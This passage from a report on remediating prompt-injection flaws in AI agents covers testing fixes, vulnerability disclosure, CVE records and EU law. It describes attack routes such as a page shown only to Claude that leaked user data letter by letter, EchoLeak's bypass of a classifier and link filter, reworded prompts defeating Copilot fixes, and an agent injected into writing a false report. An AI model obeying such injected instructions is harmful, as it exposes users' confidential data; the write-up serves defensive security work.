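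Claude's web-fetching tool already restricted where the URLs it opened could come from, and Willison (2026) had been impressed by how reliably this blocked the simplest form of data theft. But the tool made an exception for links on pages it had fetched, and in July 2026 Ayush Paul's site used that exception to extract a user's details letter by letter. Paul showed the site's pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the site harder for others to notice.

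Anthropic removed the exception, so a fetched page can no longer give the tool a set of links to choose from. It could have blocked the payload instead, for example by refusing pages with long lists of single-letter links, but an attacker could have evaded this by changing the layout.

With this fix, Claude can no longer work through a manual's chapters from its contents page, or follow a reference from one article to the next, unless its search tool finds those pages or the user pastes in their addresses. This is a real inconvenience for web research, and OpenAI's index avoids much of it. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts browsing further, since it reads only stored copies of pages.

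The change to Claude's tool closes one path. If the user has connected a mail tool, an injected instruction may still cause Claude to send an email. Protection against that has to come from the mail tool's own limits or from whoever connected it.

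## Testing whether the fix holds

Anthropic's change to Claude's web-fetching tool is easy to test, because the tool should now refuse any address that came only from a fetched page. Many fixes have no such obvious test. Rerunning the researcher's demonstration proves that a fix has failed if the attack still works, but a blocked attack is much weaker evidence that the fix holds and isn't enough reason to close the report.

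### Why a failed rerun shows little

A model can give different answers to the same request. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), researchers sent 100 requests containing injected text to five text classifiers, three times each. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, one classifier, Qwen3.8-Flash, gave the same label all three times for only 89 of the requests. An agent makes many such choices in a row, so its behaviour probably varies more.

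If an attack works 30% of the time, a single rerun will fail 70% of the time even without a fix, and three reruns will all fail about a third of the time.

Even if the original attack now fails reliably, another may exploit the same flaw. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with conventional flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent wrote a patch and another attacked the patched program. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit for the same flaw in 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the first one. None of these flaws depended on a language model, so the figure doesn't apply to prompt injection, where an attacker can also vary the wording.

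One example is plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its maintainers added a check to keep unpacked files inside a chosen folder. The check compared the file's path with the folder's path as plain text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The reported attack failed from then on, but the maintainers didn't close the gap until 2025.

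### A procedure for checking a fix

The upload flaw in Claude Cowork is a convenient example because the boundary is clear. An injected instruction must not be able to send the user's files to someone else's account. A tester could check the fix in five steps.

1. Replay the report on the old version and the new one, several times each. If the attack doesn't work on the old version, its failure on the new one means nothing. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a further run with the patch removed, in which the attack must work again. This shows that the patch stopped the attack and not some other change.
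2. Attempt the forbidden action directly, without the model. The tester sends an upload from inside the virtual machine with a second test account's key, and the proxy should refuse it.
3. Try variants that keep the root cause. The tester changes the type of file, the document that carries the instructions and the model, and looks for other functions on the approved domain that could pass data to a stranger.
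4. Do ordinary work. Cowork's own requests to Anthropic must still go through, and it must still finish the tasks people use it for.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or the list of approved domains changes.

The tester also needs a category for runs that don't show whether the fix works. Iranmanesh and colleagues record each exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and they count timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive. This category matters even more with agents. An attack may fail because the agent never opened the document or ran out of steps, even if the fix doesn't work.

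An attack can succeed without leaving any sign in the agent's final reply, so the reply is poor evidence of what the agent did. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues used software to check the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's contest. A tester should likewise check the tool calls and their effects.

### Why the model should be left out of one test

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, give a good reason to take the second step even if the replay has already failed. They built a test environment with 12 tools, wrote four versions of a checker that allows or refuses each tool call, and gave each version 33 harmful calls directly.

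| What the checker enforces | Harmful calls it allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on the tools' inputs | 18 |
| Stricter checks on the inputs | 6 |
| Only what the user's task needs, plus limits on where confidential data can go | 1 |

They also ran the checkers with two small open models that read injected text. With the smaller model, attacks got past the simple checks 10% of the time and the stricter ones 9% of the time. With the larger model, the figures were 21% and 22%. The injected text didn't vary the form of the inputs, so these runs didn't reveal the difference between the checkers. A tester who used only a live model would have rated them equal, although one allowed three times as many harmful calls.

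In the same experiments, a warning in the prompt reduced how often the larger model attempted the attacker's action from 86% to 55%, but made no measurable difference on the smaller model. So if a fix relies on the model's behaviour, the tester has to repeat the test with every model that a deployer can select. When a deployer switches to a weaker model, attacks that worked on a stronger one are a good place to start. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), such attacks were particularly likely to work on less robust models, while the reverse was not true.

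An improved defence can miss attacks that it used to stop. Anthropic reports that the classifier it strengthened after Apollo Research's tests caught more attacks overall but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Old attacks therefore belong in the test set even after a fix has stopped them.

### How LiLCVE tests a patch

Ma and colleagues built the LiLCVE dataset from 116 vulnerabilities in LLM software. For each flaw, they turned the published demonstration into a security test, then wrote variants that exploited the same root cause in other ways. They kept a variant only if it triggered the flaw on the affected version and the official fix blocked it.

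LiLCVE also includes tests of legitimate functions, some taken from the projects themselves, that passed both before and after the official fix. This requirement excludes tests that only check whether a new patch resembles the official one. LiLCVE has 429 security tests and 411 functional tests, or between three and four of each per vulnerability.

In 41 of the vulnerabilities, the exploit depends on something the model writes or decides. For these, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed examples of malicious output instead of running a live model, and checked what the software did with them. A given patch should therefore get the same result every time. This method suits fixes in the code that handles the model's output, but it can't measure how easily an attacker could get the model to produce that output, which they left outside the study.

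Testing with the variants exposed an incomplete fix in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed HTML from the model without sanitizing it. An AI repair agent added sanitization to the code that normally prepares messages, which blocked three variants. But already formatted messages skipped that code, so another test attack still succeeded. The developers' own patch sanitizes everything just before display.

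LiLCVE includes only exploit variants that the official fix blocks, so its tests can't reveal a gap in that fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore collected a second set of exploits that worked both before and after the official fix. Maintainers later closed fourteen of the gaps the researchers confirmed, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

A vendor checking a new patch has no official fix for comparison. It can ask someone outside the team to write attack variants and withhold them from the developers, as Apollo did with some of its attacks. Repeatedly attacking and repairing the patch during development also helps. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the withheld exploits that the official fixes also blocked, while patches that had gone through rounds of attack and repair blocked 84.7%.

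Someone should also read the patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for a large backlog. Expert review is worth the time for a single serious vulnerability report.

### What the tests caught in AI-written patches

Ma and colleagues used LiLCVE to test 20 combinations of repair agent and model. A patch succeeded only if the software built correctly, every attack failed and every functional test passed. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that depend on the model and 36.6% of the other flaws in LLM software.

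The results in Ma and colleagues' paper show that the 10.8-point gap is with ordinary flaws in LLM software, although the introduction describes it as a gap with conventional vulnerabilities. For conventional software they report a gap of 15.5 points, but that comparison is weaker because it uses published scores, which were available for only seven of the 20 combinations. Six of those seven scores come from SWE-bench, a collection of general software issues rather than vulnerabilities.

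Adding up the results for all 20 combinations shows which kinds of flaw were hardest to repair.

| What goes wrong | Successful repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The application executes code that the model wrote | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| The application runs a database query that the model wrote | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in its inputs | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| The application displays the model's output unsafely | 5 of 64 | 8% |
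| The application parses or dispatches the model's output unsafely | 33 of 60 | 55% |

Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one category, but some categories are so small that this could happen by chance. For example, an agent with a one-in-four chance of repairing each flaw would repair none of the four display flaws about 32% of the time. The combined counts are better evidence, and they show that agents had serious trouble with queries, tool use and display.

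The paper also reports that 72.3% of "the generated patches" passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. This figure represents 339 of the 469 failed attempts in which the agent produced a patch. If the 201 successful repairs are included, the share is about half.

Of those 339 patches, 219 kept the software working but left it open to attack. The other 120 stopped the attacks but broke legitimate functionality. A reviewer would have needed to run both the functional and the security tests to reject all 339.

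### What no success in 720 attempts means

If the fix is to make the model more resistant, a test with predetermined model outputs can't show whether it works. The tester has to attack the live system many times and count the successes. In Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, no attack succeeded in 720 attempts for each Claude model. This is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

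Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula, which for a 95% bound becomes

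*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For *n* = 720, the bound is 0.42%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the bound as 3/*n* for more than 30 trials.

But the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 4.1%. Repeated runs vary but have a lot in common, so the right bound is probably between 4.1% and the bound for 720 independent attempts.

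CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much an attack's success can depend on the scenario. In tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, five harmful tasks succeeded on average 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always include a success. Some tasks evidently kept failing however often the testers tried, so the average hid large differences between tasks.

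Small tests are even less conclusive. *DefenseComposer* (2026) calculates, with a slightly different method, that 40 runs without a successful attack are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 8.8%.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the agent is exposed to many attacks. An exposure here means reading text that contains an attack, which most emails and web pages do not. If attacks succeed in 0.1% of exposures, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. At 0.42%, the chance would be about 98%. The 720 attempts can't rule out a 0.1% rate, because it is below both bounds. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 1,000 exposures is at most 5%, a tester would need about 58,000 independent attempts without a success.

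### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

These figures are reliable only if every attempt has the same chance of success, the outcomes are independent, the tested attacks resemble those the product will face, and the product stays the same. Anthropic notes that the results could change because OpenAI released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before they appeared.

An attacker who learns from failures violates the first three assumptions. Each attempt depends on the last, the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns, and a skilled attacker looks for whatever the test left out. CAISI measured the effect on the same older model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then used some of the benchmark's tasks to develop new attacks against that model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of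 the time. Running the old attack more times would have given a more precise estimate of around 11%, but would not have revealed how vulnerable the model was to new attacks.

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore treats a whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget, however many steps it takes. A thousand messages from one person may then count as a single trial, so a test needs many separate attackers or attack searches. The 720 attempts included no such search against the models under test. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger's attack on auto mode, published less than three weeks after that result, worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version.

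### Testing a rule and sampling a tendency

Ordinary software tests work much better when a fix removes an action. For Cowork's proxy, a developer can read the code that checks the session token and test it with a valid token, another account's key, a missing token and a malformed one. The proxy should refuse another account's key no matter how persuasive the document that led Claude to use it was. If the proxy accepts the key, the developer can fix the bug and rerun the test.

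Testers have no comparable list of cases for a model's trained resistance, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. They cannot inspect the model to find out which phrasings it will follow, so they can only try some and estimate how often the attack succeeds. That estimate may not hold for other phrasings or for the next version of the model.

A rule still needs careful testing, as shown by the 18 harmful calls that passed the simple input checks, and it can block only what it can detect. With the strictest checker in place, the larger model in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment attempted the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one of the 13 tasks, where the agent had permission to write a report and the injected text made it write a false one all 12 times. The checker could verify that the agent was allowed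 to write the report, but not that the report was true.

The record of a fix should separate evidence about a rule from evidence about the model's resistance to injection. For a rule, it can list the actions the new version refuses and the ordinary tasks that still work. For the model's resistance, it should state how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, who wrote them, whether the attackers could adapt them, and which versions of the model and tools they were tested against.

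## Releasing the fix and telling the people affected

Once a fix passes its tests, it has to reach everyone who runs the vulnerable code. The vendor of a hosted service such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can fix it for every customer by updating its own servers. Software that customers have installed, pinned to one version or copied stays vulnerable until someone who has heard about the flaw replaces it.

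| Where the vulnerable code runs | How the fix arrives | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's servers | The vendor changes the service for everyone | Usually nothing |
| On the vendor's servers, with an optional protection | The vendor adds a protection that depends on a setting | Turn on the setting |
| On the customer's computer | The vendor publishes a new version | Install it, or leave automatic updates on |
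| In a workflow pinned to one version | The vendor publishes a new version, which the workflow ignores | Change the version named in the workflow |
| In a copy of the source code | It doesn't | Find the same flaw in the copy and repair it |

Developers pin versions so that a tampered release, like the unauthorised version of Cline, can't reach their workflows automatically, but pinning also blocks automatic fixes. Copied code is even harder to fix, because the developers who copied Anthropic's archived SQLite server have no update channel.

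Even ordinary updates spread slowly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, cites measurements from conventional software. Among 8.4 million vulnerable computers, silent updates took 27 days to repair half, and manual updates took 41 days. In large organisations, a patch for software on staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them.

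Customers sometimes have to act on a fix even when the vendor hosts the tool. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy, who found the self-copying attack on Copilot for Word, reported two other Copilot flaws in 2026. One let a web page plant a false memory in the assistant, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft repaired it for every customer. The other let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for example by making it put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Microsoft's protection against this works only if an administrator has turned on a feature that tags mail from external senders, so an organisation that misses the notice stays exposed. Microsoft could have turned the tag on for everyone, but that would have changed how mail looks in organisations that don't want it.

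An attack on a hosted agent may also leave no trace that the customer can find. In ShadowLeak, for example, the data left through OpenAI's servers, where customers couldn't monitor it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Only OpenAI could check whether anyone had exploited the flaw before then. The vendor of a hosted agent should therefore tell customers how long the flaw was open and whether it searched its logs for attacks.

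### What an advisory should contain

An advisory is a vendor's public notice about a flaw. For an ordinary bug, the advisory may only need to name the fixed version. If the vendor has closed one attack route but the model can still follow injected instructions, users also need to know which route is closed, which versions or dates the fix applies to, which settings to change and what an attacker could still do.

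Microsoft's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, the July 2026 advisory for the email flaw, explains the settings well. It marks customer action as required, names the feature and lists the commands that turn it on. But it doesn't explain what the attacks did, or what a hostile email could still do once the feature is on. The title is also misleading, because Microsoft's severity score rates the potential loss of confidential data as high and the potential tampering as low.

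The Copilot for Word attack is harder to write up because Microsoft had not blocked it when Måløy published on 28 July 2026. An honest notice that day could have been short.

| Item | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Route closed | None. Changes in early April and on 14 July stopped particular wordings, and others still work |
| Versions | All customers of the hosted service, before and after both changes |
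| Settings and habits to change | Choose source documents yourself instead of letting Copilot search for them; check outside documents for hidden text; compare the figures in a draft with their source before sharing it |
| Remaining exposure | An outsider's document can alter a draft and turn it into a new carrier |

Microsoft's statement to the press was less clear. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* quotes the company as saying it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Microsoft also advised customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot writes. The claim about the findings is defensible if "findings" means the exact prompts Måløy submitted, but most customers would take it to mean that the attack no longer worked.

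### How a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers. The nonprofit MITRE runs the programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

A CNA first reserves a CVE number and later publishes a record with the product, the affected versions, a description, the type of weakness and usually a severity score. Large vendors are often CNAs for their own products, so the people who decide whether a flaw gets a record know the product best but may also have reasons to keep the flaw quiet.

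Administrators depend on CVE records because their scanners compare installed versions with the versions listed as vulnerable. The record for CVE-2026-54316 listed the range of vulnerable Claude Code versions. None of the three vendors in Comment and Control published such a record, and The Next Web points out that this leaves security teams with nothing to track.

Quiet fixes also deprive researchers of data. Ma and colleagues drew their dataset from public vulnerability databases, so a flaw that a vendor repairs quietly is unlikely to appear in it or in the tests built from it. But a CVE doesn't guarantee that makers of similar products will notice. OpenCode still had its sign-in flaw more than a year after mcp-remote received a CVE for almost the same one.

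For a hosted service, a CVE record is mostly a public acknowledgement, because customers have no version to check. An example is SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw, that users need do nothing, and that the company issued the CVE for transparency. TechRadar still urged readers to "patch now" and gave the severity as 10 out of 10, whereas Microsoft scored it 6.5.

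Automated rankings can mislead in the same way. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) is a database entry for EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had repaired by June 2025. In November 2026 the entry still showed a forecast chance of about 7% that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. The entry has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts, which ranking software could use to leave such flaws off an administrator's patch list.

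### EchoLeak and ShareLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could steal data by sending the victim an email, without the victim clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three defences. A classifier failed to recognise the injected instructions, a filter for outside links missed links written in a certain way, and the content security policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on Copilot's behalf.

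Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said this was partly because the flaw was so new and Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found more problems in May. Aim waited to publish until the repair was complete, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

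Microsoft's CVE record for EchoLeak describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection". Customers can't tell from this whether Microsoft trained the classifier to recognise more malicious emails, repaired the link filter or stopped the Teams service from fetching outside addresses. A better classifier would block only the payloads it recognised, while restricting the Teams service would stop data from leaving by that route whatever the email contained.

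The ShareLeak vulnerability (CVE-2026-21520) affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. An attacker could put instructions in a SharePoint form and have an agent email customer data to an outside address. Claw Times (2026) reports that Capsule Security notified Microsoft on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched the flaw 52 days later, on 15 January 2026. It also reports that Capsule found the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving.

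Public accounts conflict on whether data can still leak after the patch. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* describes the problem as addressed, and the official record, CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), marks an official fix as available. The claim that data could still leak is second-hand but plausible, because an agent that reads a public form, sees customer records and sends email still meets all three conditions for data theft. The customer chose those connections in Copilot Studio and can also restrict them, but the official record doesn't advise doing so.

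The table compares these cases with two that had no CVE when they became public.

| Case | Report to fix | CVE | Advice to customers | What remained open or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | About five months | Yes | No action needed | Which step Microsoft closed |
| ShareLeak | 52 days | Yes | None in the CVE record | Whether data could still leave |
| PipeLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | Salesforce confirmed a fix in April 2026 | No | No advisory | Routes other than the one reported |
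| OpenCode's sign-in flaw | 30 days | No | No advisory | Installations that had not updated |

For PipeLeak, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email. Salesforce was at least open about how narrow the repair was. A CVE would have helped OpenCode's users most, because they run the program themselves and a scanner could have found the old versions.

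### Labels that don't fit

A CVE record normally includes a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software defect. Microsoft labelled ShareLeak, SearchLeak and the Outlook flaw CWE-77, command injection. It first gave EchoLeak the same label, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, and later changed it to CWE-74, the broader category for injection.

If a prompt injection is labelled as command injection, developers who follow the label will look for the wrong fix. They usually fix command injection by removing or escaping special characters, or by passing the text separately, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence with no special characters. The label also groups prompt injections with thousands of conventional flaws, so nobody can count them by searching for it. CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input that goes into a model's prompt, is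 a closer match. But it describes only how the attack enters, so the description still has to name the action that did the harm.

Severity scores also vary. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the attack reached beyond Copilot's own security boundary and could alter some data, and the database's analysts assumed neither. This disagreement is understandable because the scoring system was not designed for an assistant that reads from many other systems. But administrators who patch everything above 9 would treat the flaw differently depending on which score they used.

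### What the CVE Program and ENISA said in 2026

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages vulnerability coordination at CISA, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. Johannes Clos, a disclosure expert at the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, said he would welcome AI companies such as Anthropic as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026) reports a similar view from Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

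These statements were mainly about AI companies finding flaws in other people's software. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of such flaws. The officials did not say that AI companies should issue CVEs for prompt injection in their own products.

The CVE Program's six-month trial for leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, similarly requires a participating company to have a person validate each finding and to notify the supplier before publishing. If the supplier is itself a CNA, the AI company may not assign a CVE number. If the supplier isn't, the AI company must offer it a choice of CNA, and may assign a number itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

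Two of the pilot's other provisions would improve records of prompt injection. One calls for a CVE for every publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, whatever its severity. The other recommends describing the exposed configurations and the protections available to people who can't update immediately.

But under the pilot, companies also should not assign a CVE if the vulnerable installation is unsupported, even when untrusted input can reach it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that Claude Code Security Review should read only trusted pull requests. If vendors applied the same exception to their own products, such a warning could be enough to avoid a CVE, even though many users may never have read it.

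### Whether to publish before the path is closed

In coordinated disclosure, the finder expects a patch and keeps the details of the vulnerability private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the patch can protect users before attackers learn how the attack works.

In April 2025 the security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that this assumption fails when a vendor only blocks one prompt, because another will work, often the same day. He writes that "calling a vulnerability 'fixed' numbs defenders". He wants researchers to treat successful prompts like malware samples, which they share openly without reporting each one to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture that a vendor can correct.

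The main objection to publishing the details is that they help attackers before users can adjust their settings. Reusing a published prompt takes no skill, while a company may need weeks to find out which of its agents are affected. Sharing exact prompts also helps defenders less than sharing malware does, because antivirus software can use a shared sample to recognise the same file elsewhere, whereas an attacker can easily reword a prompt. The prompts are still useful for testing.

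Evidence is mixed on how quickly attackers respond. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI models built working attacks from public patches within hours, but they found no clear change in public records in the time between disclosure and known attacks. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay stayed between two and five days each year from 2022 to 2026. These records cover mostly conventional software, and attacks on hosted agents may never appear in them.

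The EchoLeak case is an argument for waiting to publish. If Aim had published in February 2025, it would have exposed every Copilot customer to an attack that only Microsoft could stop. Aim waited five months instead, and by then Microsoft had repaired the service and there were no known victims.

### The August 2025 reports

Johann Rehberger's series from August 2025 is a better test of Bargury's argument, because many of the vendors had not produced a fix. He published one report a day, and Willison summarised the first fifteen, which covered ten products. Some vendors had followed the usual course, with CVEs for the flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot and a fix for the coding agent Amp. But in what Willison called "an alarming number of cases", the vendor had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed.

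Willison thought vendors had mostly left flaws open where closing them would have made the tool much less useful. Google's coding agent Jules, for instance, had unrestricted internet access. Keeping a flaw secret for more months was unlikely to produce a patch if the product worked as its maker intended. But users could keep passwords and private code away from the agent as soon as they knew about the risk. Rehberger said he published so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions.

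This supports Bargury's case for publishing without a fix, but not for skipping the private report, since the vendors that fixed their products had a chance to do so before attackers knew the details. The series is also weak support for publishing the attack text. A user deciding whether to give Jules a password needs to know that an attacker can make the agent send it out, but doesn't need the exact prompt. Willison wrote his summary halfway through the month, too early to tell whether anyone had used the published prompts.

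### Copilot for Word after 144 days

Måløy reported the Word flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April Microsoft released a new editing feature that stopped his original prompt, but he got past it the same week by rewording the prompt. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. Måløy had an attack working again the next day, this time on GPT-5.6. He offered Microsoft two more weeks and then published.

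jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes his report, which gives Microsoft credit for "closing the specific payloads reported" but states that the vulnerability class remains exploitable. This is close to the distinction that Bargury wanted vendors to make, though it came from the finder.

Måløy described how the attack worked but withheld his exact prompts. He reasoned that publicity would let organisations take precautions, while silence would leave them just as exposed. His claim about silence is too strong, because more attackers learn that the route exists when it is publicised. Withholding the prompts was sensible because people who only copy published attacks would have to work out their own, although a skilled attacker could probably find new wording, as Måløy did in a day.

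The long wait was harder on users than it needed to be. By the second week of April, both sides knew that a change of wording defeated the first fix, and Microsoft could have warned customers then about the risk from outside documents. Leaving the prompts out of the warning would have avoided most of the danger of early publication, and users would have had three more months to be careful. Microsoft still deserved time to look for a broader repair, and upgrading to a better model was reasonable to try.

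### How long ordinary fixes take

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but the data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser were faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026.

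EchoLeak's fix was slow by this standard, at about five months, but ShareLeak's first patch was quick, so prompt-injection flaws don't always take longer to patch. The more important difference is whether the patch removes the flaw completely. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 conventional security fixes didn't. No comparable figure exists for prompt injection, but Copilot for Word had two incomplete fixes in 144 days and Agentforce had three published attacks in a year.

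The medians also include only flaws that vendors fixed. An unfixed flaw in Jules or Copilot for Word has no repair time, so a similar median for agents would omit it and make vendors seem faster at fixing flaws than they are.

A fixed deadline still makes sense for agents, but when it arrives, the finder should decide what to publish. If the vendor is about to close the path the attack uses, a short extension does users little harm. If the vendor has only blocked prompts and has no date for a broader fix, the finder should publish the path and the available precautions at the deadline, but not the text of the attack.

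### When a flaw affects several vendors

Aim hoped that publishing EchoLeak would make other vendors with similar flaws "wake up". Gruss named Salesforce's Agentforce and tools connected through MCP as possible examples. But publication is a poor way to warn vendors, because attackers read the report the same day. A finder who suspects that several products share a flaw should check each one, as Guan did before publishing Comment and Control, and report privately to every affected vendor.

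The finder should send each vendor a report about its own product. The report should name the unsafe action, as Thacker advises, and the step the vendor can remove. The finder should also propose the same publication date to all the vendors, because an attacker can study the first public patch and try the same attack on those that haven't released theirs.

An unpublished flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more people look for flaws. An older estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues put the chance that someone else will find a privately held flaw at about 5.7% a year, or roughly 2% over a 120-day deadline. The chance is probably higher now because of AI tools. By October 2026, three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The finder and the vendors should therefore agree in advance on what they will publish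 if the details leak, including any feature that users should switch off.

A vendor should fix its own part of the attack path without waiting for other vendors to accept responsibility. If it sees the same flaw in a supplier's component or a competitor's product, it should forward the report to that company, with the finder's agreement. Products that need separate fixes should have separate CVE records that refer to one another, and the vendors can ask the CVE Program to settle any dispute about who assigns them.

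If the attack works only when a customer combines two products, each vendor's advisory should name the other product and the setting that disconnects them. The vendors may not know which customers use both, and an administrator who runs both may read only one of the advisories.

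## Legal duties to report, update and compensate

Vendors have mostly been free to choose how they handle a vulnerability report, including whether to tell anyone about it. That began to change on 11 September 2026, when the first reporting duties in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) took effect. Other duties follow in stages. The Act covers software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the maker is based.

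| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive: compensation | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) says enforcement authorities are likely to consult it.

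The AI Act matters less here because its relevant requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an ordinary email or coding assistant is not normally one. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, which describes prompt injection well.

### Who counts as a manufacturer, and of what

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, even if the product is free. A company that combines another firm's model with several connectors and sells the result is therefore the manufacturer of the whole. A business that only uses an agent internally is not a manufacturer, because it doesn't supply a product.

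Hosted services are harder to classify. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that software that users only reach remotely is usually outside the Act. But SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by a security consultancy, explains that a remote service counts as part of an installed product if it processes data at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the service's software or took responsibility for its development.

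Claude Code seems to meet all three conditions, since it runs on the user's computer but depends on models that Anthropic hosts. If an editor such as Cursor calls another company's model, that model looks more like a third-party component, which the editor's maker has to assess but did not develop. An assistant that people use only in a browser is probably outside the Act, but it may be covered once the company also offers a phone app, because the app can't work without the service.

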